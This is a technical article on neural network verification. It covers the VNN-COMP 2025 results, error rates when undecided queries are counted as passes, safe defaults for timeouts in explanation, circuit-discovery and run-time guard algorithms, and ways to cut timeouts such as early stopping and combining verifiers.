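The 2025 VNN-COMP competition provides newer evidence from a wider range of networks, and all its tools ran on the same queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled every query in 12 of the 16 regular benchmarks and had no verdict marked incorrect. One of the 12, SoundnessBench, contains only violated queries by design. The other 11 have 1,969 queries, of which 1,140 hold and 829 are violated. Subtracting another tool's correct verdicts from these totals shows how many of its undecided queries hold and how many are violated.

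The table does this for four tools, using the counts that Kaulen and colleagues published. One of the tools, nnenum from Stony Brook University, entered only nine of the eleven benchmarks.

| Tool | Undecided, property holds | Undecided, property violated | Error rate if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 88 | 2 | 2.2% |
| nnenum | 328 | 35 | 9.6% |
| NNV | 695 | 535 | 43.5% |

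"Undecided" includes crashes and "unknown" results as well as timeouts, because the competition scores all three zero. The figures also depend on α,β-CROWN's verdicts being correct.

PyRAT and NNV entered the same eleven benchmarks, so the difference between them does not come from the mix of queries. PyRAT found 827 of the 829 counterexamples, so nearly every query it left open holds. NNV left open about 61% of the queries that hold and 65% of those that are violated. Because these rates are so similar, an undecided result from NNV is almost no evidence of whether the query holds. Of the 535 counterexamples NNV missed, 471 were in safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without safeNLP, its error rate would be about 13%.

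A user can judge a tool's timeouts by how it handles violated queries on similar problems. If it almost always finds a counterexample when one exists, its timeouts are mostly queries that hold. The total number of queries a tool solves is not enough to judge this. PyRAT and nnenum left similar numbers of queries that hold undecided in these benchmarks, but treating an undecided query as a pass is wrong 15 times as often for nnenum as for PyRAT.

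Two benchmarks in the competition's extended track test more directly how often a failed attack misses a counterexample, because their proposers had already attacked the queries. One contains 200 robustness queries on vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. The α,β-CROWN team had removed the queries on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, along with those that were easy to prove. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200, and none of the three tools that entered found a counterexample. The benchmark therefore contains no known wrong pass, though α,β-CROWN left 75 queries open.

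The other benchmark concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its proposers adjusted the size of the input changes and the limits on the outputs until a simple PGD attack found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 queries, refuted five and left six undecided. Passing all 69 because the attack failed would therefore have been wrong for five to eleven of them, or 7% to 16%.

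### A tool that passed queries without proof

One competitor, SobolBox, reported "holds" based on a failed search for a counterexample. The tool, written by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box. It samples the region with a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling, then uses local optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further. If the range of outputs it has found satisfies the property, SobolBox may report "unsat", a result labelled "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool's own description.

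The organisers scored the competition twice. At zero tolerance, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property when they ran it on their own machine. The other scoring also accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than 0.000001, because rounding can differ between machines. With this allowance, SobolBox's accepted "holds" verdicts fell from 1,122 to 740 and its incorrect results rose from 55 to 437.

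If all the incorrect results were "holds" claims, SobolBox made 1,177 such claims, and either 4.7% or 37% of them were wrong. The counts by benchmark explain the jump:

| Benchmark | Accepted "holds", zero tolerance | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Accepted "holds", with allowance | Incorrect, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 795 | 21 | 413 | 403 |
| ACAS Xu | 118 | 1 | 118 | 1 |
| Logical formulas | 0 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
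| Six others | 209 | 0 | 209 | 0 |

All of the change comes from safeNLP, where 382 claims moved from correct to incorrect.

The higher figure is almost certainly closer to the truth. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 safeNLP queries and reported counterexamples for the other 647. PyRAT also reported 647 counterexamples, NeuralSAT 645, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, 644. If only 433 queries hold, SobolBox was right on at most 433 of its 816 "holds" claims. In the zero-tolerance results, the organisers still accepted 795 of those claims, so on at least 362 queries they credited both SobolBox's "holds" and α,β-CROWN's "violated".

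The 33 incorrect results on logical formulas may be reports of "violated" without a valid counterexample, which Kaulen and colleagues count in the same column as wrong "holds" verdicts. Half of those 100 queries hold, but SobolBox was not credited with a "holds" verdict on any of them. A sampler that wrongly passed 33 violated queries would probably also have passed some of the queries that hold. Without these 33 results, the error rates are 1.9% and 35%.

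Even the corrected rate averages over very different problems. On safeNLP, where each query has 30 inputs and 60% of the queries are violated, 49% of SobolBox's claims were wrong. Across ACAS Xu and the six other benchmarks, it made 328 claims, and the competition marked one as wrong. Many of those networks have only a few inputs, which makes them easier to sample, and on some benchmarks nearly every query holds. One benchmark has 194 queries and no known counterexample, so a tool that reported "holds" every time without running the network would have no claims marked wrong there.

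### What the scoring rewards

Suppose a tool has run out of time and guesses "holds" instead of accepting zero points for a timeout. A correct verdict earns ten points and a wrong one loses 150, so if q is the probability that the organisers mark the guess as wrong, the expected score is

10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q.

This is positive when q is below 6.25%. The guess may be false much more often than that, because the organisers mark "holds" as wrong only when another tool submits a valid counterexample. If f is the probability that the property is violated and r is the probability that some tool then refutes the claim,

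q = f · r.

For timeouts like GLPK's, where f = 23%, guessing is worthwhile as long as other tools would refute fewer than about 27% of the false claims. With f = 13.6%, as in the assumed example, that limit rises to 46%. A developer therefore gains most by guessing on the hardest benchmarks, where few tools find counterexamples.

All 50 queries in SoundnessBench are known to be violated, so any "holds" verdict is wrong. At zero tolerance, NeuralSAT still received 120 points for 12 such verdicts and CORA received 180 for 18, because the counterexamples that contradicted them did not pass the strict check. With the allowance, all 30 were scored as incorrect. The tools did not necessarily guess, since a fault in a verifier can produce the same result.

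The organisers' method of combining benchmarks weakens the penalty further. They divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the highest total that any tool achieved there and multiply by 100. In the published tables, a negative total becomes a score of zero. With the allowance, SobolBox had −54,170 points on safeNLP, so it scored zero there instead of 64.4. Its overall score fell only from 593.3 to 529.0, even though it had 382 more incorrect results. A tool that would otherwise solve nothing on a benchmark can therefore guess on every query there without lowering its overall score.

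False claims can also lower the scores of other tools. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported "holds" for 190 of 200 queries and found no counterexamples, possibly by using its statistical method. At zero tolerance it had the highest total, 1,900 points. α,β-CROWN produced 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples but got a benchmark score of 67.9. With the allowance, 19 of NNV's claims counted as incorrect, its total fell to −1,140, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100. NNV dropped from fifth to sixth place overall.

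The true number of false claims was probably higher than 19. The benchmark's proposers say they kept around 18% of queries with known counterexamples, which would be about 36 queries. If so, a tool that reports "holds" on all but ten queries must be wrong on at least about 26.

To address this problem, the organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, plan to use the known answers for benchmarks that have them, and in the longer term they want tools to submit proofs of their "holds" verdicts. The 2026 competition still put the burden of proof on the tool that reports "violated". Until tools have to submit proofs, a "verified" count from the competition is the number of claims that nobody successfully refuted. For a tool such as α,β-CROWN, which had no incorrect results under either scoring, the count is also good evidence that the tool proved its claims, but this isn't true for SobolBox.

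### Estimating the rate for one's own timeouts

These percentages do not carry over directly to other networks or verifiers. Someone with many timeouts can estimate their own error rate by rechecking a random sample of them with a much longer time limit, a stronger attack or a second verifier.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 timeouts and picks 50 at random. Extra work proves 35, refutes four and leaves 11 undecided. Between 8% and 30% of the sample would then have been wrong passes. Dropping the 11 would give 10%, a figure with the same weakness as a robust accuracy score that leaves out timeouts. With only 50 queries, the evaluator also has to allow for considerable sampling error. If the upper end of the range is too high for the intended use, more work on the 11 will narrow the range faster than a larger sample would.

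## Timed-out checks inside a larger procedure

In a robust accuracy score over 200 images, one wrong pass changes the result by half a percentage point. A wrong pass can do more damage inside an algorithm that uses each verdict to choose its next step, because later steps depend on it and the final output may lose the property the verifier was meant to guarantee. The algorithm also needs a next step when a query times out, so its programmer cannot simply report an interval.

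### Explanations built one feature at a time

One way to explain a classification is to name a sufficient set of input features, such as pixels. A set is sufficient if, when its features keep their values, no change of up to ε to the others can alter the network's answer. The set of all features is always sufficient, so an explanation is only useful if it is small.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each query lets the current feature and all those freed earlier vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the answer stays the same, the feature becomes free. If it finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed and joins the explanation. In the paper's example with nine features, the verifier proves six queries and finds counterexamples for features 4, 5 and 8, which form the explanation.

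The last successful query covers all the freed features together, so it proves by itself that the explanation is sufficient. Keeping a feature fixed after a timeout does not affect this proof, but it may make the explanation larger than necessary, because the network's answer may not depend on that feature.

To measure this effect, Wu and colleagues replaced their complete verifier, which had 300 seconds per query, with a bounding method. The average explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 of the 784 pixels for handwritten digits, but only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels for traffic signs. They used an ε of 5% for the digits and 0.5% for the signs, and bounding alone is often enough when ε is small.

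Freeing a feature after a timeout removes it from the explanation, but nobody has proved that the remaining features are sufficient. The explanation may not be smaller, either. If the timed-out query had a counterexample, every later query has it too, because later queries free the same features and more. A good verifier then finds a counterexample each time, and the algorithm keeps features it could otherwise have freed. If the verifier proves a later query, that proof also covers the query that timed out.

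A single line of code can determine whether a timeout frees a feature or leaves it fixed. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that any tool that can decide whether a counterexample exists can drive this kind of search, provided it meets a few conditions. Its algorithm frees a feature, then fixes it again if the tool reports a counterexample. If the tool always reaches an answer, a feature stays free only after a proof that no counterexample exists. But if the tool times out, the feature also stays free, because no counterexample was reported. The safe version leaves the feature free only if the tool returns "holds" and fixes it again after any other result.

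De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, propose a third way to handle timeouts. Their example is a small network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The verifier proves the queries for features 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on feature 7. If feature 7 stays fixed, the verifier proves the query for feature 8 and times out on feature 9, so the explanation is features 6, 7 and 9. Their method instead labels feature 7 "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries, but still lists it in the explanation. The verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so the explanation is features 6, 7, 8 and 9, with only feature 7 marked unknown.

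A program that counted the timeout as a pass would run the same queries as the alternative method and report 6, 8 and 9. That explanation is no smaller than 6, 7 and 9, and it has no proof.

De Palma and colleagues compared the two safe methods on larger networks, with 60 seconds per query:

| Network and images | Timed-out features stay fixed: size (with counterexample) | Time | Timed-out features vary: size (with counterexample) | Time |
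|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 247.8 (0) | 2,690 s | 254.7 (160.3) | 613 s |
| 3 layers, photographs | 461.0 (0) | 8,984 s | 462.1 (210.4) | 1,151 s |
| 7 layers, digits | 452.0 (0) | 14,318 s | 456.7 (207.3) | 4,447 s |
| 7 layers, photographs | 730.7 (0) | 25,487 s | 733.3 (467.0) | 6,533 s |

The figures are averages over only ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger. But when timed-out features stayed fixed, the verifier never found a counterexample, so every feature in every explanation was there because its query had timed out. This is probably because each query freed only one feature beyond those the verifier had already proved could vary, which kept the queries in a range where it could neither prove nor refute them. If the timed-out features are allowed to vary instead, the region grows until counterexamples appear.

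These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they look, because they may also change the unknown features. In the nine-feature example, feature 8 has a counterexample when feature 7 varies too, but the verifier proved that feature 8 can vary safely along with features 1 to 5.

The fixed features are sufficient at every stage, so a user can also stop the whole search early and use the features still fixed as the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares search methods by the size of the explanation each reaches within 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 seconds for photographs and 10,000 seconds for traffic signs.

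Wu and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors, a popular tool that offers no proof. They kept the pixels in each explanation, replaced the rest with parts of other images and checked whether the classification changed. After ten replacements per image, the classification had stayed the same for 85% of the digit explanations. After 1,000, that share was only 37%, and for traffic signs it fell from 72% to 15%. An unproved explanation can therefore look much better after a short test than after a long one. The results do not compare Anchors and VeriX on equal terms, because replacing the background is a much larger change than the ones VeriX allows.

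### Finding a circuit inside a network

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a similar search to the inside of a network. It aims to discover circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole, so that people can study them. The components are single neurons in a small digit classifier and convolutional filters in three other networks. (A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at every position in an image.) Removing a component means setting its output to zero.

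A circuit is faithful if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input near any of three given images. For classifiers, the comparison uses only the score of the correct class. Since a verifier takes one network at a time, the researchers join the circuit and the full network into a single network with a shared input and bound the difference between the two outputs. The search then works as follows:

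1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Take the next component, beginning with the last layer.
3. Run α,β-CROWN on the circuit without that component.
4. If the verifier proves that this smaller circuit is faithful, remove the component. Otherwise keep it.
5. Stop after trying every component once.

A query that passes its 45-second limit returns "unknown", which is not a proof, so under step 4 the component stays. The final circuit is therefore always one that the verifier has proved faithful, or the whole network if it proved no removal. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search with a much weaker test in step 3, which compares the outputs only on the three images themselves. They then used the verifier to check the circuits this produced:

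| Network | Sampled circuits: average size | Share faithful | Proved circuits: average size | Share faithful | Average search time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

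The sampled searches took less than a second on average. The 100% figures follow from the removal rule, whereas the shares for sampled circuits are measurements.

The published shares of faithful circuits exclude circuits whose final check timed out, which made up 1% of the sample on MNIST, 1.6% on GTSRB, 1% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on TaxiNet. On TaxiNet, the figures correspond to nine faithful circuits out of 100, 86 unfaithful ones and five undecided. The true share of faithful circuits there is therefore between 9% and 14%, still far below 100%.

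Dropping timeouts matters more in a second experiment, where the removed components can take any values that inputs near the given images could produce in them. On CIFAR-10, 31 of the 100 cases timed out. Among the other 69, 32 circuits passed when the search had set removed components to zero, and 23 passed when it had set them to their average values. The missing cases could reverse that order, but they could not bring either method close to 100%. Even if all 31 circuits were faithful, the totals would be 63 for the zero setting and 54 for the average setting.

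Timeouts during the search affect only the size of the proved circuits. On CIFAR-10, the search spent an average of about 41 seconds on each of the network's 72 filters, so some filters may have stayed in the circuit only because their queries timed out. A proved circuit can also be larger because it has to work throughout the region, not just on three images. The average sizes do not show how much each cause contributes.

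Even without timeouts, one pass may leave unnecessary components in a circuit. Two components can cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives conditions under which adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Under those conditions, if the verifier decides every query, one pass yields a circuit that would become unfaithful if any group of components were removed. If a query times out, the circuit is still proven faithful, but it may contain components that could be removed.

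### A guard that checks each input

A verifier or an attack can also run while a classifier is in use. Marro and Lombardi describe a defense called Counter-Attack, which attacks each input as it arrives. If the attack finds a change of at most ε that changes the classifier's output, the defense flags the input. The system can then reject the input or pass it to a person or to a slower but more robust model.

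The guard works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes an image x by at most ε into an image x′ that the network classifies differently. Then x is a counterexample for x′ within the guard's search region. An exact attack succeeds whenever a counterexample exists, so it will find x or another counterexample, and the guard will flag x′. The guard will also flag unaltered inputs that lie close to a decision boundary. It will not detect a misclassified input if the network gives the same wrong label to everything in the search region.

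An attacker can still try to fool the guard with a change larger than ε, but has to find a point where the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere within ε of it. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such a point exists is, in the worst case, probably harder than running the exact guard. They expect it to be easy in practice if the attacker may make changes much larger than ε.

The errors that remain depend on how the guard checks the input:

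| Check | Can accept an input that has a counterexample | Can flag an input that has none |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack that finishes | no | no |
| Heuristic attack | yes | no |
| Bounding method | no | yes |

The two example networks from earlier show both errors. Suppose the input is x = 0 and ε = 1, so the guard must search from −1 to 1. It should flag the input on the network with k = 6, which has a counterexample at 0.7, and accept it on the network with k = 4. A guard that runs PGD from ten random starts accepts the input on both networks 35% of the time, which is wrong for k = 6. A guard that uses interval arithmetic without splitting flags the input on both networks, so it is always wrong about k = 4.

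Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the two kinds of check. A fast attack can flag many inputs, and a bounding method can accept many of the others. A complete verifier can use the remaining time on the rest. If the verifier has not finished checking an input by the deadline, the guard should flag that input, because accepting it would break the guarantee that no accepted input has a counterexample within ε.

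In a made-up example, 1,000 inputs arrive. The attack finds counterexamples for 60, and the bounding method proves 850. Of the remaining 90, the complete verifier proves 40, refutes 10 and times out on 40. A guard that flags timeouts accepts 890 inputs, all with proofs, and flags 110. A guard that accepts timeouts flags only 70, but up to 40 of the 930 inputs it accepts could have counterexamples.

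Flagging an input is only safe if the system can then handle it safely. A website can reject a flagged image, but a taxiing aircraft still has to steer, so it needs a backup such as stopping or handing control to the pilot. The backup also needs enough capacity, because an attacker might send many inputs that make the verifier time out.

### How errors accumulate

Some claims are true only if every verdict behind them is correct. An engineer might split a large region into 100 boxes, run one query on each and claim that the property holds throughout. Suppose all 100 queries time out, and the engineer passes them because each is 97% likely to hold. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 passes are right is

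0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

On average, three of the boxes contain a counterexample. Three wrong passes out of 100 would raise a robust accuracy score by three percentage points, but here even one wrong pass makes the claim false.

If the verifier proved 90 of the boxes and the other ten passed without proof, the probability would be 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. To be 95% sure of all 100 without any proofs, the engineer would need each pass to be about 99.95% likely to be right. The comparisons with exact solvers showed that error rates are often much higher than the 0.05% this allows.

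Independence is a strong assumption, because passes are often wrong for the same reason, such as an attack that fails in flat regions. The probability that all 100 passes are right would be 97% if the errors always occurred together, but it could be below 4.8% if they tended to occur in different runs. However the errors are related, the probability of at least one is no more than the sum of the individual error rates. With 100 passes at 3% each, that sum is 300%, so the bound gives no assurance.

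In the greedy search for an explanation, each new set of freed features contains all the earlier ones, so if the last set is safe to free, the others were too. Someone who guessed some answers along the way can therefore restore the guarantee with a single query that proves the final set safe. If that query fails or times out, they have to go back to the last set the verifier proved safe.

The same approach works for circuits, since only the final circuit has to be faithful. The sampled searches on CIFAR-10 took an average of 0.23 seconds, and 46 of the 99 circuits with a verdict passed the final check. Those 46 have the same guarantee of faithfulness as circuits from the 50-minute search. It would make sense to sample first and run the longer search only when the final check fails.

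A run-time guard has no final output to check, so each wrong acceptance takes effect immediately. An average error rate may also understate the risk, because an attacker can look for inputs on which the guard's search fails.

### Choosing the safe default

How an algorithm should treat a timeout depends on what it claims about its final output. One kind of wrong verdict would make that claim false, either "holds" on a query that is violated or "violated" on a query that holds. The algorithm should treat a timeout as the other verdict.

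For explanations, circuits and guards, a false "holds" breaks the claim, so a timeout should count as a counterexample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also has a method that calculates a minimum size for any faithful circuit, and there the safe choice is to count a timeout as "holds". The method looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the rest of the network unfaithful. When adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. The smallest selection that does so gives the minimum size.

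Suppose components A and B are each a blocking set on their own, and a circuit made of just these two is faithful. The minimum size is then two. If the query about removing C times out and the program records C as another blocking set, the calculated minimum wrongly rises to three. The program should instead leave C out of its list of blocking sets. Leaving out a set whose query timed out may make the calculated minimum lower than the true one, but it is still a valid lower bound.

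| Claim about the output | Wrong verdict that breaks it | What to do after a timeout | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is sufficient | "holds" | keep the feature fixed | larger explanation |
| The circuit is faithful | "holds" | keep the component | larger circuit |
| No accepted input has a counterexample | "holds" | flag the input | more flagged inputs |
| No faithful circuit is smaller than n | "violated" | do not record a blocking set | lower value of n |

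Some claims have two parts that need opposite defaults, such as the claim that an explanation is sufficient and contains no unnecessary features. A false "holds" breaks the first part, and a false "violated" can break the second. In that case, the algorithm should keep the timed-out features fixed and label them in its output. For the breast cancer example, the output could read: "Features 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient. Feature 6 has a counterexample; the queries for 7 and 9 timed out, so they may be unnecessary."

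## Getting more from a limited time budget

A safe default for timeouts keeps a claim true but weakens it, so it helps to have fewer timeouts. Raising the time limit on every query can reduce them, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) gave α,β-CROWN up to 600 seconds for each of 500 queries about a vision transformer. The run took 41.86 hours on a graphics processor and settled 251 queries. The 249 timeouts account for about 41.5 of those hours, so the settled queries averaged only about five seconds each. Doubling the limit could have added another 41.5 hours.

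### Cheap steps first

Someone with many queries and a fixed number of hours can treat the hours as a shared pool:

1. Run a short adversarial search on every query and close those with a counterexample.
2. Run a fast bounding method on the rest and close those with a positive lower bound.
3. Run branch and bound on what is left, with a short limit.
4. Give a longer limit to the unfinished queries that are still making progress or whose answer matters most.
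5. For the remainder, try a weaker query.

If most of the properties probably hold, swapping the first two steps saves a little time.

A fixed limit per query wastes the time that easy queries leave unused, even in a verifier such as α,β-CROWN that already attacks and bounds before it branches. As an example with made-up success rates, suppose there are 1,000 queries and ten hours, which is 36 seconds per query if all get the same limit. The attack takes two seconds per query and refutes 250. The bounding method takes one second for each of the other 750 and proves 450. These steps use 46 minutes and leave about 110 seconds for each of the remaining 300 queries. If a round of branching with a 30-second limit then settles 180, the last 120 can have about 200 seconds each.

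### Stopping runs that will not finish

Kaulen, König and Hoos trained classifiers to predict early whether a run would reach the 600-second limit without a verdict. They recorded the state of each run every ten seconds and trained a separate classifier for each checkpoint. Each classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. If the predicted probability of a timeout exceeds a chosen threshold, the run stops and returns "unknown".

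Some of the classifier's inputs are fixed near the start of the run, such as the margin on the original image, the lowest margin the attack found, the initial lower bound and the number of undecided ReLUs. Others are updated as the search proceeds, including how many pieces the verifier has created and bounded, what share it has closed, the depth of the search tree and the current overall bounds.

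The experiments covered eleven benchmarks and three branch-and-bound verifiers (α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval). With a threshold of 0.99, early stopping cut total running time by 64% on average, and the verifiers settled almost as many queries as before. Among queries still running after ten seconds, the classifiers identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. On the vision transformer, running time fell from 41.86 hours to 1.94, and α,β-CROWN still settled all 251 queries.

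A lower threshold saves more time but loses more verdicts. These are the results for 500 queries on a CIFAR-100 classifier:

| Threshold | α,β-CROWN: hours | Settled | VeriNet: hours | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 24.73 | 361 | 40.25 | 279 |
| 0.99 | 4.91 | 360 | 19.52 | 279 |
| 0.9 | 2.07 | 356 | 6.09 | 268 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 343 | 1.79 | 233 |

A wrong prediction leaves undecided a query that the verifier would have settled. This widens the interval for robust accuracy but cannot produce a false verdict. The worst losses at 0.99 came where the classifiers had been trained on few examples of one outcome. On one small digit-recognition network, early stopping saved α,β-CROWN about 16 minutes but lost ten of its 979 verdicts. On a small network that classifies photographs, VeriNet settled no more than 15 queries after the first ten seconds, and early stopping lost eight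 of them.

The 64% does not include training time. Kaulen and colleagues simulated early stopping on recorded runs, and they trained each classifier on full-length runs of four fifths of the benchmark's queries. On the vision transformer, 400 full-length runs would take about 33.5 hours, so someone with only 500 queries would save 19% in total. With 5,000 similar queries, the saving would be about 88%. The method therefore suits people who check many similar queries.

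For a smaller job, a short first round gets much of the benefit of early stopping. On the small photograph classifier, α,β-CROWN settled 193 of 500 queries in 51.73 hours, at least 178 of them in ten seconds or less. With a flat ten-second limit, it would have settled those 178 in at most 1.4 hours. With early stopping, it settled 192 in 2.47 hours.

The number of pieces and the current lower bound are the best guides to which of the remaining runs to extend, since they were among the most useful inputs to the classifiers for α,β-CROWN. The number of undecided ReLUs helped little, probably because 600 seconds was too short to explore the whole tree anyway. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the exact running time from the first ten seconds, but the predictions were too unreliable to use.

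### Several verifiers on one budget

König and colleagues measured how much a second verifier adds on 79 networks, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 100 images per network and ε = 0.012, and ran five verifiers on CPUs and three on GPUs, all with default settings and an hour per query. They then calculated which queries the two leading CPU verifiers would settle with half an hour each, so that the pair used no more time than one verifier alone.

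| ReLU networks, 2,500 queries each | Best tool, one hour | Second tool, one hour | Both, half an hour each | Any of five, one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,754 (nnenum) | 1,817 | 1,913 |
| Photographs | 915 (Neurify) | 841 (VeriNet) | 963 | 972 |

Splitting the hour between two tools produced 1% more verdicts on digits and 5% more on photographs. On photographs, the pair came within nine queries of the number settled by all five tools together, which had five times as much total time as the pair.

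The best verifier to add to another is the one that settles the most queries the first cannot, which may not be the one that settles the most overall. König and colleagues calculate each tool's marginal contribution, the number of queries that would go unsettled if it were removed from the group. On digits, BaBSB settled only 358 queries but had a larger marginal contribution than VeriNet.

Some of these differences come from file formats and unsupported layers. Neurify failed on many digit networks because it could not read the shape of their inputs. Each of the five processor-based tools returned errors other than timeouts or memory failures on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph queries. A second verifier can therefore help even if its mathematical method is no better.

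Combining verifiers adds less when one of them is already strong. Among the verifiers that use graphics processors, the best one settled 2,247 digit queries, and all three together settled 2,308. On photographs, the figures were 2,332 and 2,364. Graphics processors cost more to rent, so König and colleagues also compared the tools at equal cloud prices by dividing the time limit for these verifiers by 46.9, which reduced an hour to about 77 seconds. The verifiers that use graphics processors were still the cheapest choice in many cases.

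### Searching the likeliest pieces first

In the small example from Fukuda and colleagues, a better order of splitting would have saved two of the seven bounding calls. To choose the order, they give each open piece a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

λ · (depth ÷ K) + (1 − λ) · (p ÷ p_min).

Depth is the number of splits that led to the piece, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the piece's lower bound and p_min is the lowest such bound. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between depth and the bound. A very negative bound raises the score because the piece looks far from proved. Depth raises it because each split tightens the enclosure, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm.

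Always exploring the branch with the highest score could trap the search in a bad part of the tree. The tool ABONN therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds a bonus for branches it has visited less often. Across 552 queries on five networks, ABONN's largest speedups over existing verifiers were 15.2-fold on digits and 24.7-fold on photographs.

Checking the pieces in a better order helps mainly on violated queries. If the property holds, the verifier has to close every piece regardless of order, and the same splitting rule produces the same number of pieces. But when fewer violated queries time out, fewer timeouts would be wrong if counted as passes.

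### Reusing work from related queries

Searching for a safe radius or an explanation involves many similar queries about the same network, and most verifiers start each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to reuse some of the work. When a verifier proves that no counterexample exists with a certain combination of active and inactive ReLUs, it records the combination as a conflict, much as NeuralSAT records clauses within a single query. Later queries can then skip that combination.

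The reuse is sound only if the later query's region lies inside the earlier one and every output that now counts as a failure also counted as one before. In the k = 6 network with reference input x = 0, a run with a radius of 1 establishes that no counterexample has the first unit inactive, because the margin is 0.5 wherever x is at most 0.6. This still holds with a radius of 0.65. A run with a radius of 0.65 also establishes that no counterexample has the first unit *active*, because the margin does not fall below 0.2 in that region. Reusing this second result with a radius of 1 would make the verifier skip the counterexample at x = 0.7 and report a false property as proved.

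A binary search over radii moves both up and down, so each query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger radius. Conflicts from queries that timed out can be reused too, because each one is valid as soon as the verifier has closed that piece of the search, so some of the time spent on an unfinished query is still useful.

The experiments used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. In searches for the safe radius of each of 1,000 handwritten digits, reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. It also raised the number of searches that finished from 160 to 185, which left more than 800 unfinished.

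Reuse worked better with repeated input splitting. The researchers tested it on the 491 queries that needed splitting, out of 680 from the training of a neural network meant to certify a spacecraft docking controller. Marabou first tried each query for five seconds. After a timeout, it halved the widest input range and tried both halves with a limit 1.5 times as long, repeating this as needed for up to 1,200 seconds in total. Because the halves lie inside the original region, all the conflicts found there still apply and can be reused. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92, and raised the number of queries settled from 489 to all 491.

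The gain was small for explanations of traffic-sign classifications. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could reuse. For those 70, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 features to 844.2 within the same time budget.

### Asking a weaker question

When a query still times out, the verifier may be able to decide a weaker property, one that must hold whenever the original does. A counterexample to the weaker property also refutes the original, but a proof of the weaker property leaves the original undecided.

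| Change to the query | Example | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller radius | ε = 0.02 instead of 0.03 | no change of up to 0.02 alters the answer |
| Fewer free inputs | only the pixels in one corner may vary | no change of up to ε in that corner alters the answer |
| Fewer rival classes | for an image of a 3, ignore class 8 | the network always answers 3 or 8 |
| Looser output limit | a prediction may miss its range by 0.3 | the prediction never misses by more than 0.3 |

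Rival classes can be checked separately, so dropping one is useful when the verifier times out on only one or two. If it rules out eight of the nine rivals for an image of a 3 but times out on class 8, the network can only answer 3 or 8 under the perturbations checked. For a traffic-sign classifier, it may be enough to know that a stop sign is never classified as a speed limit sign.

The report should give both results, for example "undecided at ε = 0.03; holds at ε = 0.02". If it gives only the second, readers will not know that the first check failed to finish.

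### Brackets for the safe radius

Shrinking the radius leads to the more informative question of how large ε can be before the answer changes. A proof at one radius also holds for every smaller radius, and a counterexample remains valid for every larger one.

If a verifier proves robustness at 0.02, times out at 0.03 and finds a counterexample at 0.04, the largest safe radius lies between 0.02 and 0.04. Counting the timeout as either a pass or a violation would move one end of this range to 0.03 without evidence. The search should keep both ends and try other radii, such as 0.025 and 0.035. It should also measure the largest pixel change in the counterexample. If that change is 0.037, the upper end falls to 0.037 without another query.

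Bosman and colleagues save time by running queries at two radii in parallel. The verifier can stop the query at the smaller radius if it first proves the one at the larger radius, or stop the larger if it first refutes the smaller. Compared with running one query at a time, this cut average elapsed time per image by 31% but raised processor time by 25%.

They then collect the lower ends of the brackets for many images into what they call a robustness distribution, which shows the share of images that the verifier has proved robust at each ε. The upper ends give a second curve, the share of images with no known counterexample within ε. The true curve lies between the two, so they give an interval for robust accuracy at every radius.

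The choice of radius can decide which network looks more robust. On training images that the networks classified correctly, one digit classifier had 100% robust accuracy at ε = 0.012, and another had 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first had 49% and the second 66%.

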